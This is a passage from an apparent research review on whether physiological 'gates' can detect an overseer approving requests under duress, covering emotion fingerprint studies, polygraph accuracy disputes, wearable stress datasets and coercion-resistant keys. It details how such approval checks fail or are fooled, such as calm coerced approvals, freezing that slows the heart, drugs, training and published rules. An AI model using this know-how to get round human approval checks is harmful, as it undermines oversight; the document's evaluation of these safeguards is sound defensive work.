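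Defenders of the fingerprint theory have since argued that researchers had used the wrong timescale, because averaging over a whole film would hide a pattern that lasts a few seconds. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022), Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues played film clips meant to elicit awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love to 45 healthy adults with a mean age of 74. They recorded eight signals, condensed each second of data into five combined measures and averaged these across the volunteers. A program then sorted the seconds into five clusters without labels showing which clip each came from. The clusters matched the clips closely, with a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 100 per cent.

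Individuals were much less predictable than the group. During each clip, people spent on average only 24 to 45 per cent of the time in the state typical of that clip, compared with the 20 per cent expected if all five states were equally likely. The states usually lasted two to six seconds, and weaker versions appeared while people rested. How long someone spent in a state was unrelated to how strongly they reported feeling the emotion.

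Each emotion also had only one clip, and everyone saw the clips in the same order, so the states may reflect the particular films or their order rather than the emotions. None of the clips was meant to evoke fear. Pasquini and colleagues think it unlikely that they found the single fingerprint of any emotion. Their method would also be hard to use at an approval gate, because an overseer acts alone, with no group to average over, and a one-minute average would blur states that last a few seconds.

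Research on fear itself gives the theory some support. *Are you afraid?* reports brain and bodily patterns that recurred across several kinds of frightening scene, along with responses specific to each scene. The recurring patterns were identified by comparison with a baseline, so they are evidence that fear differs from rest but don't show whether it differs from anger.

Researchers on both sides have mostly tested their own theories. Quigley and Barrett share senior authorship of the 2018 meta-analysis. Their earlier review, *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?* (2014), had already found minimal evidence of consistent or distinctive patterns, and it also presents their own theory, which predicts such variation. Pasquini and colleagues expected to find patterns and chose emotions for which earlier studies had reported them. Even the most favourable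 results are averages over many people, but a gate has to assess one person at one moment.

### Daily life and reported feelings

If laboratory emotions are too weak, researchers can study people in ordinary life. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) had volunteers wear heart sensors for eight hours a day for about 14 days. A phone prompted the volunteers whenever they were keeping still and the time between their heartbeats changed by more than about 167 milliseconds, a threshold adjusted for each person. For the typical 40-year-old described earlier, that would mean a jump from 71 to 88 beats a minute. At each prompt, the volunteers rated how pleasant and how activated they felt, and described the feeling in their own words.

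A program sorted each person's episodes by six measures of the heart and blood flow and found 219 recurring patterns across 46 people, with three to eight per person. People used the same word for several patterns and many words for the same pattern, whereas each pattern should have gone with particular words if each emotion had its own bodily pattern. The words volunteers used for the most common pattern included "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored". Ratings of pleasantness differed reliably between patterns in only 2 of the 46 people, about as many as expected by chance, and ratings of activation did so in 4. Posture distinguished the patterns better than feelings did.

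The study only partly addresses Levenson's point. The emotions were real, but most of the volunteers were students, often in class or at a desk, and few are likely to have been terrified. The sensors also did not record skin signals. The results do show that a sitting person's heart rate can change sharply without any particular emotion, and an overseer will usually be sitting.

Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) examined how closely bodily responses match reported feelings in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*. They showed 56 pictures to 51 people, recorded heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size, and asked how pleasant and how intense each feeling was. Pupils widened and skin conductance rose when people reported more intense feelings, but the links were modest and varied considerably between people. Skin conductance and pupil size, which researchers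 often treat as interchangeable signs of arousal, did not predict each other from one picture to the next.

Cuve and colleagues then looked for the main ways in which all the measurements varied together. One dimension, which accounted for 29 per cent of the variation, combined bodily signals and reported feelings. Another, which accounted for 25 per cent, consisted almost entirely of bodily signals. Much of the variation in bodily signals was therefore unrelated to what people said they felt.

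A classifier that used both dimensions labelled pictures as negative, neutral or positive with 50 per cent accuracy on new data, where chance was 33 per cent. Even that figure overstates what the sensors can do alone, because the dimensions were partly derived from the volunteers' own ratings. The mostly bodily dimension added nothing to the classifier's accuracy. A gate could not rely on honest ratings, since a coercer can dictate what the overseer says about her feelings.

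### When threat slows the heart

A threat can slow the heart as well as speed it up. *Freeze for action* describes freezing as a state of attentive immobility that animals enter when a predator is near but has not yet attacked. Keeping still helps them avoid notice and perceive more. Both branches of the autonomic nervous system become active at once, and the heart slows because the parasympathetic branch dominates. When an attack is imminent, the sympathetic branch takes over and the animal fights or flees.

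The figures for the typical 40-year-old show how the pulse can slow during alarm. Suppose a threat doubles the sympathetic shortening of the interval between heartbeats from 35 to 70 ms and raises the parasympathetic lengthening by a fifth, from 280 to 336 ms. The interval becomes 600 − 70 + 336 = 866 ms, and the heart slows from 71 to 69 beats a minute although both branches are more active.

*Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* reports a similar response in people, whose heart rate fell more when they saw more negative pictures. *Defensive freezing and its relation to approach–avoidance decision-making under threat* describes an experiment closer to an overseer's position, in which volunteers made decisions involving different amounts of money and numbers of electric shocks. Their hearts slowed, on average, while they waited to decide. The number of shocks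 at stake made no clear difference to the slowing, so heart rate did not indicate how bad the threat was.

Freezing may be especially relevant to an overseer who has received a threat she can't escape but that no one has carried out yet. According to *Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans*, people who face a distant but inevitable threat sway less, their skin conductance rises, and their hearts slow. The average effect on heart rate variability in the pooled fear studies is positive, which also hints at stronger parasympathetic activity, although its interval includes zero.

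A slow heart doesn't prove that someone is afraid. People also become still when they notice something new, a reaction called orienting, and an overseer who reads an unusual request may simply be orienting to it. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* notes that orienting usually fades sooner than freezing, as the new thing becomes familiar. It also describes the findings on human freezing and preparation for action as mixed. Freezing varies with personal history. *Incident experience predicts freezing-like responses in firefighters* links freezing-like responses to firefighters' experiences at work, and *Reduced Freezing in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Patients while Watching Affective Pictures* reports that people with post-traumatic stress disorder freeze less.

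A rule based only on a fast pulse, like the "coercion risk" in LICET's first version, would therefore rate an overseer who freezes in fear as low risk. LICET's current distance score works better here because it includes skin conductance and measures changes from baseline in either direction. Any rule based on average heart rate could also miss a heart that slows and then speeds up within the same minute.

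### Fear and its cause

Even a device that recognised fear without error would make mistakes about duress, because duress is a situation and fear is only one possible response to it. The device would pass the coerced but calm overseer from the first section, and it would refuse the uncoerced overseer deciding about the power grid if the decision frightened her.

The size of these errors would depend on how many coerced and uncoerced overseers are afraid. If 70 per cent of coerced overseers were afraid at the moment they approved, and 3 per cent of uncoerced overseers were afraid for other reasons, a perfect fear detector would have a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent as a test for duress. Both shares are invented, since nobody has measured them, but better sensors or software could not raise the resulting sensitivity or specificity as long as the gate relied on fear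 alone. A better test would need information from outside the overseer's body about why she was afraid, such as who was in the room or what message she had received that morning.

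## What a century of polygraph testing shows

Polygraph examiners try to find out why someone is aroused by varying the questions and comparing the responses. Their machines record breathing, skin conductance, relative blood pressure and often the narrowing of small blood vessels, so their sensors overlap considerably with those of a bodily-signal gate. Police forces and security agencies have relied on polygraphs since the early twentieth century, so researchers probably know more about the errors of this test than about those of any other test that infers a state of mind from the body.

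### How the two main tests work

The most common format worldwide is the comparison question test. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes a series that usually includes three relevant questions and three comparison questions. A relevant question concerns the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" A comparison question is one that nearly everyone answers with a lie or some doubt, such as "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" In one variant, the examiner tells the suspect to lie on the comparison questions.

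A thief should respond more strongly to the question about the safe than to the comparison question, and an honest suspect should do the reverse. The examiner scores the difference between the two responses on each signal, often from −3 to +3, and adds up the scores. A clearly negative total counts as deceptive, a clearly positive total as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive.

The traditional theory is that people respond most to the question that worries them most. But a man wrongly accused of killing his wife may find "Did you kill her?" far more upsetting than a question about petty theft, and the examiner would then judge him a liar. In *Essentials of the Relevant Issue Gravity (RIG) Strength*, the polygraph researcher Ginton (2020) replaces worry with attention, arguing that the relevant issue holds a liar's attention more strongly than a truthful person's. This version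 has a similar problem, because the issue could also hold the attention of an innocent widower.

The concealed information test is used to check whether a suspect recognises details that only the culprit and the police should know. If a burglar stole 740 dollars, the examiner might read out five sums, one of them 740. In theory, people orient to something significant, and only the burglar should find 740 more significant than the other sums. If an innocent suspect is equally likely to respond most strongly to any of the five, he has a one-in-five chance of responding most strongly to the right one, and a 1.7 per cent chance of doing so on four or more of six such questions. The examiner can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate in advance, which is impossible with comparison questions.

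The concealed information test depends on the police keeping details of the crime secret and on the culprit having noticed and remembered them. Honts and colleagues, who favour the comparison question test, point out that these conditions rarely hold and that in the available data from real cases the test misses many guilty people. Japan is the only country whose police use it widely, and even there examiners run only about 5,000 tests a year, enough for about 0.6 per cent of the criminal acts police investigated in 2018.

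### The 2003 review

The National Research Council committee found 52 laboratory datasets that met its minimum standards, with 3,099 examinations. Typically, some of the volunteers committed a mock crime, and all of them denied it during the test. Most volunteers were students, military trainees or other people who were easy to recruit. The committee also found seven usable datasets from real investigations, with 582 examinations.

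| Evidence | Datasets | Median accuracy index | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratory studies | 52 | 0.86 | middle half 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Comparison question tests in the laboratory | 37 | 0.85 | middle half 0.83 to 0.90 |
| Concealed information tests in the laboratory | 13 | 0.88 | middle half 0.85 to 0.96 |
| Real investigations | 7 | 0.89 | full range 0.71 to 1.00 |

All four medians are far better than chance and better than most of the single-emotion figures in the previous section. The difference between the two test formats was too small to be statistically reliable.

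Accuracy varied widely around these medians. Sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 per cent in studies with a threshold that falsely flagged about 10 per cent of truthful people, and from about 64 to 100 per cent in those that falsely flagged 30 per cent. Small samples explain part of this, since the median study had only 48 people. The committee also looked at test format, study quality, sample size and funding, and none explained much of the rest. Accuracy had not improved over the decades and, if anything, was slightly lower in later studies. An agency that adopted the test would therefore have had little idea where in the range its own results would fall.

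All these studies concerned a specific incident, such as a theft. In screening, the examiner has no particular act in mind and no reason to suspect the person being tested. A gate that checks every approval resembles screening, for which the evidence is weaker. In one of three experiments that Barland, Honts and Barger reported in 1989, examiners missed 66 per cent of the guilty volunteers. A US Defense Department study of its Test for Espionage and Sabotage did much better, with a sensitivity of about 85 per cent and a specificity of about 78 per cent, but the study's procedure hid false alarms. Guilty volunteers had been told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so an examiner who accused an honest volunteer quickly learned of the mistake. The examiner could then look for another reason for the reaction and have the volunteer removed from the study.

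Only one study used real screening, and it did not meet the committee's standards. It covered 769 tests of people applying for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and gave an index of 0.81. The examiners scored the tests by general impression, so other examiners might get quite different results.

In several of the screening experiments, examiners could tell who was lying but not which answers were lies. That is a serious problem for a method based on comparing answers, and it would also matter for a gate. If arousal does not reliably coincide with the question that caused it, a reading taken while an overseer looks at a request is weak evidence that the request alarmed her.

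Errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Some people's skin conductance often jumps for no visible reason. Waid and Orne found in 1980 that innocent volunteers of this type were more likely to look guilty, and that guilty volunteers with steadier skin conductance were more likely to escape detection. A later study for the Defense Department found no such link, so the question is open. If Waid and Orne were right, a gate would repeatedly refuse some honest overseers.

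The National Research Council committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can distinguish lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It also thought the published figures overstate accuracy in practice, but could not estimate by how much. Medical tests usually do worse in general use than in their first trials, which have the best equipment and staff and the clearest cases. Laboratory polygraph studies have the same advantages, and they test people soon after the mock crime, before memories or feelings fade. In real investigations, the examiner often knows the evidence against the suspect. An examiner who believes the suspect is guilty can ask the questions in a way that helps produce the expected result.

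### The dispute since 2003

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the later research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* and argued that the committee's conclusions still stand. They think the comparison question test does better than chance, but that its error rate is unknown and the quality of research has changed little. They also accuse supporters of the test of misrepresenting the 2003 report as evidence of high accuracy.

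Honts and colleagues disagree. They pooled 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions, and 59 of the datasets were too recent for the 2003 review. They included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard, to test whether features of a study affect its results. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar have criticised the test for decades, Honts has researched it since 1980, and Handler works for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests.

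The pooled effect size was 0.69. This is the correlation between the truth (coded −1 for guilty and 1 for innocent) and the examiner's decision (coded −1 for deceptive, 0 for inconclusive and 1 for truthful). Inconclusive results lower the correlation, but by less than errors do. A test would score 0.69 if it got 77 right, got 12 wrong and left 11 undecided out of every 100 liars, and did the same for every 100 truthful people. Honts and colleagues convert the figure to an accuracy index of 0.91, slightly above the 2003 medians. By comparison, people who judge lies from speech and behaviour alone are right about 54 per cent of the time.

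The two sides therefore largely agree on what the studies found but disagree about whether to believe it. Honts and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. The results of small studies were scattered evenly on both sides of the average, and the trim-and-fill method added no missing results. This gives some reassurance about unpublished failures, but doesn't rule out a flaw that inflates large and small studies alike. The results also varied far more than expected by chance, and sampling error accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation. Honts and colleagues accept that factors they didn't test must have affected the results, and warn readers not to assume that every comparison question test is accurate.

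### The confession problem

To check whether a polygraph result was right in a real case, a researcher has to know whether the suspect was lying, and the usual evidence is a confession. But police often interrogate a suspect because he failed the polygraph, so the result affects which cases end in a confession. This can make accuracy estimates based on confessions badly misleading.

Suppose police investigate 400 thefts, each with two suspects, one of whom is guilty. The examiner picks one suspect at random and tests him. If he fails, the police interrogate him and the testing stops. If he passes, the examiner tests the other. Half of the guilty suspects confess when interrogated, and no innocent suspect does. The polygraph is broken and gives each suspect a 50% chance of failing, guilty or not.

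1. In 200 cases, the guilty suspect goes first. He fails in 100 of them and confesses in 50.
2. In the other 200 cases, the innocent suspect goes first. He passes in 100 of them, and the examiner moves on to the guilty one, who fails in 50 and confesses in 25.
3. Years later, a researcher collects every case with a confession. The files contain 75 guilty suspects, all of whom failed, and 25 innocent suspects, all of whom passed.

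The examiner ran 600 tests on the broken machine and got about 300 wrong, but the machine appears to have made no errors in the 100 tests that reached the researcher. The guilty suspects who passed went home and the innocent suspects who failed had nothing to confess, so neither group gave the confession that would have revealed the error. False confessions make the problem worse, because when an innocent person fails and then confesses, the test is counted as a success.

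Honts and colleagues object that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar treat a thought experiment as evidence. That's fair, since a thought experiment can show only that the bias could be large. It may be smaller in practice, because some real cases have independent evidence and some people confess after passing. But Honts and colleagues also describe the field studies as "disturbingly invariant", with nearly all of them relying on a confession by the suspect or someone else. So there is no good way to find out how large the bias is, and pooling 50 studies with the same flaw doesn't remove the flaw.

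Ginton tried to do without confessions by studying pairs of people in real cases whose accounts contradict each other, so that one of them must be lying. The basic idea is easiest to see in a simplified form. If the examiner judges each person correctly with probability p, and the two tests are independent, he will find exactly one liar in a pair when he is right about both or wrong about both. The share of such consistent pairs is

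c = p² + (1 − p)²

and, as long as the test is better than chance, solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

If 82 per cent of pairs are consistent, the accuracy is 90 per cent, and the researcher never needs to know who was lying.

The assumption of independence is hard to meet, however. An examiner who has judged one person a liar knows that the other should be truthful. If he let that guide him every time, all the pairs would be consistent, and the formula would give perfect accuracy for a worthless test. Examiners could reduce this risk by scoring each chart without knowing the other result.

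Iacono and Ben-Shakhar criticised the method in 2019. Ginton defended it in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020), and Ben-Shakhar and Iacono replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity* (2021). Honts and colleagues think the paired studies help their case. They argue that if confessions had greatly inflated the other field results, the paired method should give lower ones, but the two paired studies scored 0.80 and 0.72, compared with an average of 0.71 for field studies. This argument is the best available reply to the confession problem, but it rests on two studies, and the pairing can itself bias results upward.

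### Leak inquiries and AI-aided analysis

US agencies have expanded their use of the polygraph while the argument continues. Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reports that the FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it was testing employees to find out who had talked to the press, and that the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security were also using the tests in leak inquiries. *Trump Administration Using Polygraphs to Investigate Unclassified Leaks* recounts that nine current and former federal employees told Reuters journalists about a campaign against leaks, including minor ones.

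The largest known case came in August 2026, when investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's planning and advisory staff, to find the source of reports about a munitions shortage caused by the war with Iran. They asked officers and civilians whether they had given such information to any journalist, according to *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026). Polygraphs are routine in security clearances, but *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that analysts and officials called testing on this scale in a leak inquiry rare or even unprecedented. By late November, the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with the test, according to *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026).

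In an inquiry of this kind, investigators know that a leak occurred, but they ask a broad question of many people, most of whom are presumably innocent. If one of the 50 were the leaker, a test that falsely flagged 16 per cent of truthful people would also implicate about eight colleagues.

An article in Defense One (2025) repeated the old objection that people may sweat and tremble from fear, anger or frustration without lying. O'Neill (2026), drawing on 27 years at the CIA, calls polygraph tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* and warns about the certainty they seem to offer.

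A polygraph can be useful to an investigator even if its readings are inaccurate, because people who believe it works may confess or decide not to leak. The National Research Council committee distinguished this usefulness from accuracy, and found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. Long use by the FBI or the Pentagon is therefore poor evidence that the readings are accurate. A gate based on bodily signals might likewise deter a coercer who believed it worked, but a coercer who read LICET's published rules would know that nobody has tested those rules on coerced people.

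An agency that mainly wants confessions may also choose a threshold that nobody would accept at a gate. According to Honts and colleagues, testimony in a 2016 criminal case showed that the FBI tried hard to avoid missing liars, cared little about false alarms and treated inconclusive results as deceptive. Honts calculated that only 17 per cent of innocent people would escape interrogation under this policy.

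The Pentagon has explored whether AI could improve the test. For *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) obtained slides about tools that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate whether someone can be trusted. When she asked about criticism from scientists, lawyers and AI auditors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency replied that its polygraph modernisation does not involve generative AI, large language models, or analysis of facial expressions or voices. It did not address the slides' other models, which look for "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

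In 2003, the committee thought that computer scoring could improve accuracy in theory, though probably only modestly. Machine learning has advanced enormously since then, and a modern model might well find patterns in polygraph charts that examiners miss. But it would have to learn from examples reliably labeled as truthful or deceptive, and better software can't supply those labels. In real cases, most labels would come from confessions, so the model would learn to repeat the decisions of the examiners whose suspects confessed. In mock crimes, the labels would be correct, but the subjects would feel only mild fear.

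### From lies to duress

The polygraph's greatest advantage over a bodily-signal gate is the comparison question. A suspect may arrive tired, ill or full of coffee, but he is just as tired for one question as for the next. Suppose a signal depends on how aroused the person is that day compared with usual, s, on momentary noise, e, and on an extra response, d, to whatever troubles him. The response to the relevant question is s + d + e₁, and the response to the comparison question is s + e₂. Subtracting one from the other leaves

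d + e₁ − e₂

and the day's general arousal has dropped out. A gate subtracts a baseline that it recorded on other days, which leaves

s + d + e

so an overseer who slept badly can look the same as one who is under threat.

How much this matters depends on how much people's arousal varies from day to day. In an invented example, the extra response d is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and daily arousal s has a standard deviation of 2. An examiner who averaged nine pairs of questions would have an accuracy index of 0.93 for distinguishing people with the extra response from people without it. A gate that took one reading would score 0.62. More readings during the same approval would raise that only to 0.64, because they reduce the noise but not the daily variation. Whatever the numbers, extra measurement on the day cannot remove s unless the gate has something to compare the response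 with.

A designer could try to add a comparison by mixing decoy requests with the real one. The decoys would have to worry a free overseer more than the real request does and a coerced overseer less, and such decoys are hard to devise. Routine decoys would fail with the overseer deciding about the power grid, who would react far more to the shutdown than to a password reset even if nobody was threatening her. Dramatic decoys might work better, but overseers would soon learn to recognise them, and regularly frightening staff would ruin the gate's baselines.

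The concealed information test is even less suited to detecting duress. It could perhaps show that an overseer recognised a blackmailer's name or a phrase from a threatening message, but the test's designer would have to know the name or phrase already, and would then have little need for a sensor.

Polygraph examiners also know which issue they are investigating, conduct a long interview and can ask what was on the suspect's mind, whereas a gate has one request and perhaps a minute of data. These differences all suggest that the polygraph's accuracy index of 0.86 overstates how accurate a gate would be. A gate would also share the polygraph's vulnerability to drugs and training.

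The comparison may be unfair to the gate. A father who hears that his children will be hurt has far more to fear than a student who denies stealing an envelope. If d is much larger under a threat than during a lie, a crude test might detect duress better than a refined one detects deception. This is plausible for the overseer with an armed intruder behind her chair. With a d of 6 in the example above, even the gate's single reading would reach an index of 0.97.

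The polygraph research offers some support for the reply, but less than it first seems to. Honts and colleagues found that the effect size rose with the stakes, from 0.61 with no incentive to 0.65 with some and 0.76 in real cases. But nearly all the real cases depend on confessions to establish the truth, which could produce the same rise. When Honts and colleagues looked only at experiments, where the truth was known, the difference between no incentive and some incentive was not statistically significant. The National Research Council committee had already noted that, in theory, higher stakes could either raise or lower accuracy, because they frighten innocent people too. Only one laboratory study it reviewed had consequences that mattered to the volunteers' lives, and that study was too small to be useful.

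A stronger response to threats would help a gate catch frightened overseers, but it would not reduce false alarms or catch a coerced overseer who approves calmly. Fear of the gate itself may add to the false alarms. For example, an honest overseer whose last three approvals were refused will probably be tense at the fourth.

The confession problem may be the most useful warning for anyone who wants to deploy a gate. If the gate refused an approval, the operator would investigate and might discover a threat. If it allowed a coerced approval, nobody would have a reason to investigate, and the overseer would have a strong reason to keep quiet. After a few years, the operator's records could contain a handful of proven cases of duress, all caught by the gate, even if it had missed most of the others. To estimate the misses, the operator would have to investigate a random sample of the approvals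 the gate had allowed and find a way to make it safe for a threatened overseer to tell the truth.

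## Wearable stress detectors and direct attempts to detect coercion

Stress researchers avoid the polygraph's confession problem by causing the stress themselves. A researcher who tells a volunteer to count backwards in sevens knows when the task began and ended, and can label every second of the recording. Engineers train software on such recordings to detect stress from a chest strap or a watch, and often report accuracies of about 90 per cent or more. A few researchers have tried to detect coercion in much the same way, and some report even higher figures, but they applied the label to something milder than coercion.

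### How researchers record stress

Most stress-detection software is built using a small number of public datasets, as Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data*. One is WESAD, which LICET cites and which Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) describe in *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*. Fifteen people aged 24 to 35 wore one device on the chest and another on the wrist while they rested, watched amusing video clips, did mental arithmetic and gave a speech. They also reported how they felt, but the standard labels record only which part of the session they were in. The best software that Schmidt and colleagues tried was 93 per cent accurate at telling stress from rest or amusement, and 80 per cent accurate when it also had to tell rest and amusement apart.

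The SWELL-KW dataset is closer to an overseer's working day. According to the *SWELL-Knowledge Worker Dataset* site, 25 people wrote reports, made presentations, read email and searched for information while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Cameras recorded their faces and posture, and software logged their computer use. The researchers caused stress by interrupting participants with emails or giving them too little time.

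Nobody was coerced in either experiment. Honest overseers feel the kind of stress in SWELL-KW every week, and a good gate should let them through. So a detector that scores well on SWELL-KW by flagging time pressure would be a bad duress detector.

### Familiar people and strangers

An accuracy figure for a stress detector means little without knowing whether the software was trained on data from the people it was tested on. Researchers can train it on 14 of the 15 people in WESAD, test it on the fifteenth, and repeat the process until each person has been left out once. Or they can train it on part of everyone's recording and test it on the rest. Oliver and Dakshit (2025) used both methods in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, with the same neural network design. The network used one second of one signal to classify a person as being in the neutral, stress or amusement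 condition.

| Signal from the chest device | Accuracy on strangers | Accuracy on familiar people |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram | 83.0% | 99.9% |
| Movement (best of three directions) | 80.0% | 99.8% |
| Skin conductance | 75.3% | 99.9% |
| Breathing | 69.0% | 99.9% |
| Muscle activity | 60.7% | 99.9% |
| Temperature | 55.0% | 99.9% |

Across all eight channels, mean accuracy was 72 per cent on strangers and 99.9 per cent on familiar people.

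Some of the results on strangers are weaker than they look. From temperature, the network correctly labelled 34 per cent of the readings in each condition, on average, compared with the 33 per cent it would have got by giving every reading the same label. It did better with two of the three movement channels than with skin conductance. An accelerometer records movement and posture, so the network had probably learned partly how people held themselves during each task, which is weak evidence of how alarmed they were.

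The results on people in the training data have a different weakness. Each volunteer came for only one session, so Oliver and Dakshit warn that their comparison can't separate the effect of training on a person's data from the effect of training on that day's recording. Temperature, for example, drifts slowly, so each reading resembles the one a few seconds before it. A network trained on the earlier reading and its label can guess the later reading's label without having learned anything about stress.

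A gate would have more data on the overseer than the first test had on its strangers, but less than the second had on its subjects. It would have her own resting baseline, which the network lacked for strangers, and this might raise its accuracy above 72 per cent. But it would have no recordings of her under duress, whereas the software that scored 99.9 per cent had trained on labelled stress from the same person in the same session.

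Other near-perfect results need the same scrutiny. Schreiber and colleagues mention a network that used heart rate variability to tell three SWELL-KW conditions apart with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but they note that nobody has validated it on another dataset.

### New studies and new devices

Software for a real gate would also have to work with sensors and tasks that its developers did not choose. Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*. Thirty-five undergraduates wore laboratory electrodes, a chest strap, a research wristband and a sports watch at the same time. They rested for ten minutes, then counted backwards in sevens, heard sudden loud noises and held a hand in ice water for four minutes each, with rests in between.

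The team tested software trained on the other students in the study and a tool trained on an earlier study. The table gives the median accuracy index across students for distinguishing the first rest period from the arithmetic task.

| Device | Signals | Trained on the other students | Trained on an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory electrodes | Heart and skin | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Laboratory electrodes | Heart only | 0.755 | 0.794 |
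| Wristband | Heart and skin | 0.953 | 0.723 |
| Wristband | Heart only | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Chest strap | Heart only | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Sports watch | Heart only | 0.961 | 0.968 |

Most of these results held up well from one study to another. However, when the software used skin conductance from the wristband, the index fell from 0.953 to 0.723. The heart-only tool's index did not fall on the same wristband, so the skin readings are the most likely cause, although the two tools also used different kinds of model. Peeters and colleagues' finding that two skin sensors on one wrist often disagree supports this explanation.

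The index also varied widely between students around the median of 0.723. For a quarter of them it was about 0.40 or lower, which is worse than chance, so the tool more often than not rated them as more stressed at rest than when doing sums. A company that tested a gate on its whole staff might see a respectable average and not notice that the gate was useless for one overseer in four.

On heart signals alone, the laboratory electrodes did worse than the sports watch, with an index of 0.755 against 0.961, even though both recorded the same hearts at the same time. Differences in how software extracts and cleans heartbeats may therefore matter as much as sensor quality.

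Mental arithmetic may also have been easy to detect. When Amin and colleagues added the loud noises and the ice water, the heart-only index fell to 0.73 for both the chest strap and the watch. That's worrying for a gate, because a sudden noise is probably more like a threat than arithmetic is. Arithmetic also takes effort without involving any danger, so a detector that recognises it almost perfectly might flag an overseer who was carefully checking the figures in a payment request.

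The experiment gave the software two other advantages. The ten minutes of rest always came first, so any signal that drifted steadily through the session would have helped separate rest from stress. Amin and colleagues also rescaled skin conductance to a range of 0 to 1 to reduce differences between people. If they did this over a whole session, they needed its highest reading, which a gate wouldn't have at the moment of approval.

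### From the laboratory to daily life

The simplest laboratory tests compare stress with sitting quietly, but overseers climb stairs, argue with colleagues and drink coffee before they approve things. Schreiber and colleagues made new recordings during physical exercise, mental tasks and a stressful social evaluation. Their software distinguished stress from rest with 89 per cent accuracy, which fell to 82 per cent when exercise was added as a third category. Three-way choices are harder in general, so exercise may not explain the whole drop.

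Schreiber and colleagues list public recordings from drivers and hospital workers and call for more tests of whether stress detectors work on new groups of people. In daily life, researchers usually don't know when stress begins, so they have to ask people, who forget, round off or answer without much thought. These errors can make a sensor look less accurate than it is. If 15 per cent of people's reports are wrong, a sensor that made no mistakes would match only 85 per cent of them.

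Unreliable reports are unlikely to explain all of the gap between laboratory and daily-life results, though. In Hoemann and colleagues' daily-life recordings, heart patterns were a poor guide to how activated volunteers felt, and this was true for nearly all of them. The volunteers reported activation rather than stress, but it is hard to see how heart patterns could support an index of 0.95 for stress in the same setting.

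A gate would be easier to build than an all-day stress monitor in one respect, because it needs a reading only when a request arrives. The overseer could sit still for a minute first, which would reduce errors from movement. Sitting still would not help if the overseer had just come from an argument or found the request itself alarming.

### Police officers on duty

In 1979, researchers who wanted an automatic duress alarm for security guards reported on a study of 22 police officers in Albuquerque, 20 men and two women. The officers had carried tape recorders that logged their heart rates during routine work and life-threatening situations. The researchers developed rules that compared these readings with laboratory baselines, then calculated how quickly and reliably each rule would have raised an alarm. They judged that heart rate could probably signal abnormally high stress quickly and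 covertly, but this is a judgement about feasibility, not an error rate.

These officers faced real danger, which none of the later experiments could reproduce. But danger was only a proxy for coercion. Nobody was forcing the officers to do something they would otherwise refuse, so the recordings could show at most that an alarm responds to emergencies. Officers in danger also often run or struggle, which raises the heart rate even without fear, while a coerced overseer will probably be sitting at a desk.

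### Keys that a frightened person cannot produce

Gupta and Gao, in *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (2010), proposed a lock that raises no alarm. Instead, the user's calm skin conductance becomes part of the key, along with a spoken password, so that a frightened user can't open the lock even if she wants to. For skin conductance it works like this:

1. The user gives several samples while calm, and the system converts each sample into a row of numbers.
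2. For each position in the row, the system works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the samples and compares them with a threshold t. If μ + kσ is below t, her calm reading is reliably low at that position. If μ − kσ is above t, it is reliably high.
3. At a reliable position, the system stores a piece of the key where her calm reading will point and random data where the opposite reading would point. At an unreliable position, it stores valid pieces in both places.
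4. When she later tries to open the lock, a new reading selects one piece at each position. The system tolerates a few wrong pieces, but with too many it can't rebuild the key.

The number k sets how strict the standard is for counting a position as reliable. A larger k leaves fewer positions where the system can detect a change, so the lock rejects fewer calm users but opens for more frightened ones.

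Gupta and Gao recruited 43 students. In one experiment, the students looked at pleasant landscapes and then watched a horror film, while a speaker played fake heartbeats that grew faster. In the other, they typed sentences after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and destroy the data. The computer restarted after three minutes whatever they did. A researcher left them alone with the error messages for a while, then came in and accused them of pressing the key. Some students apologised repeatedly, and some confessed.

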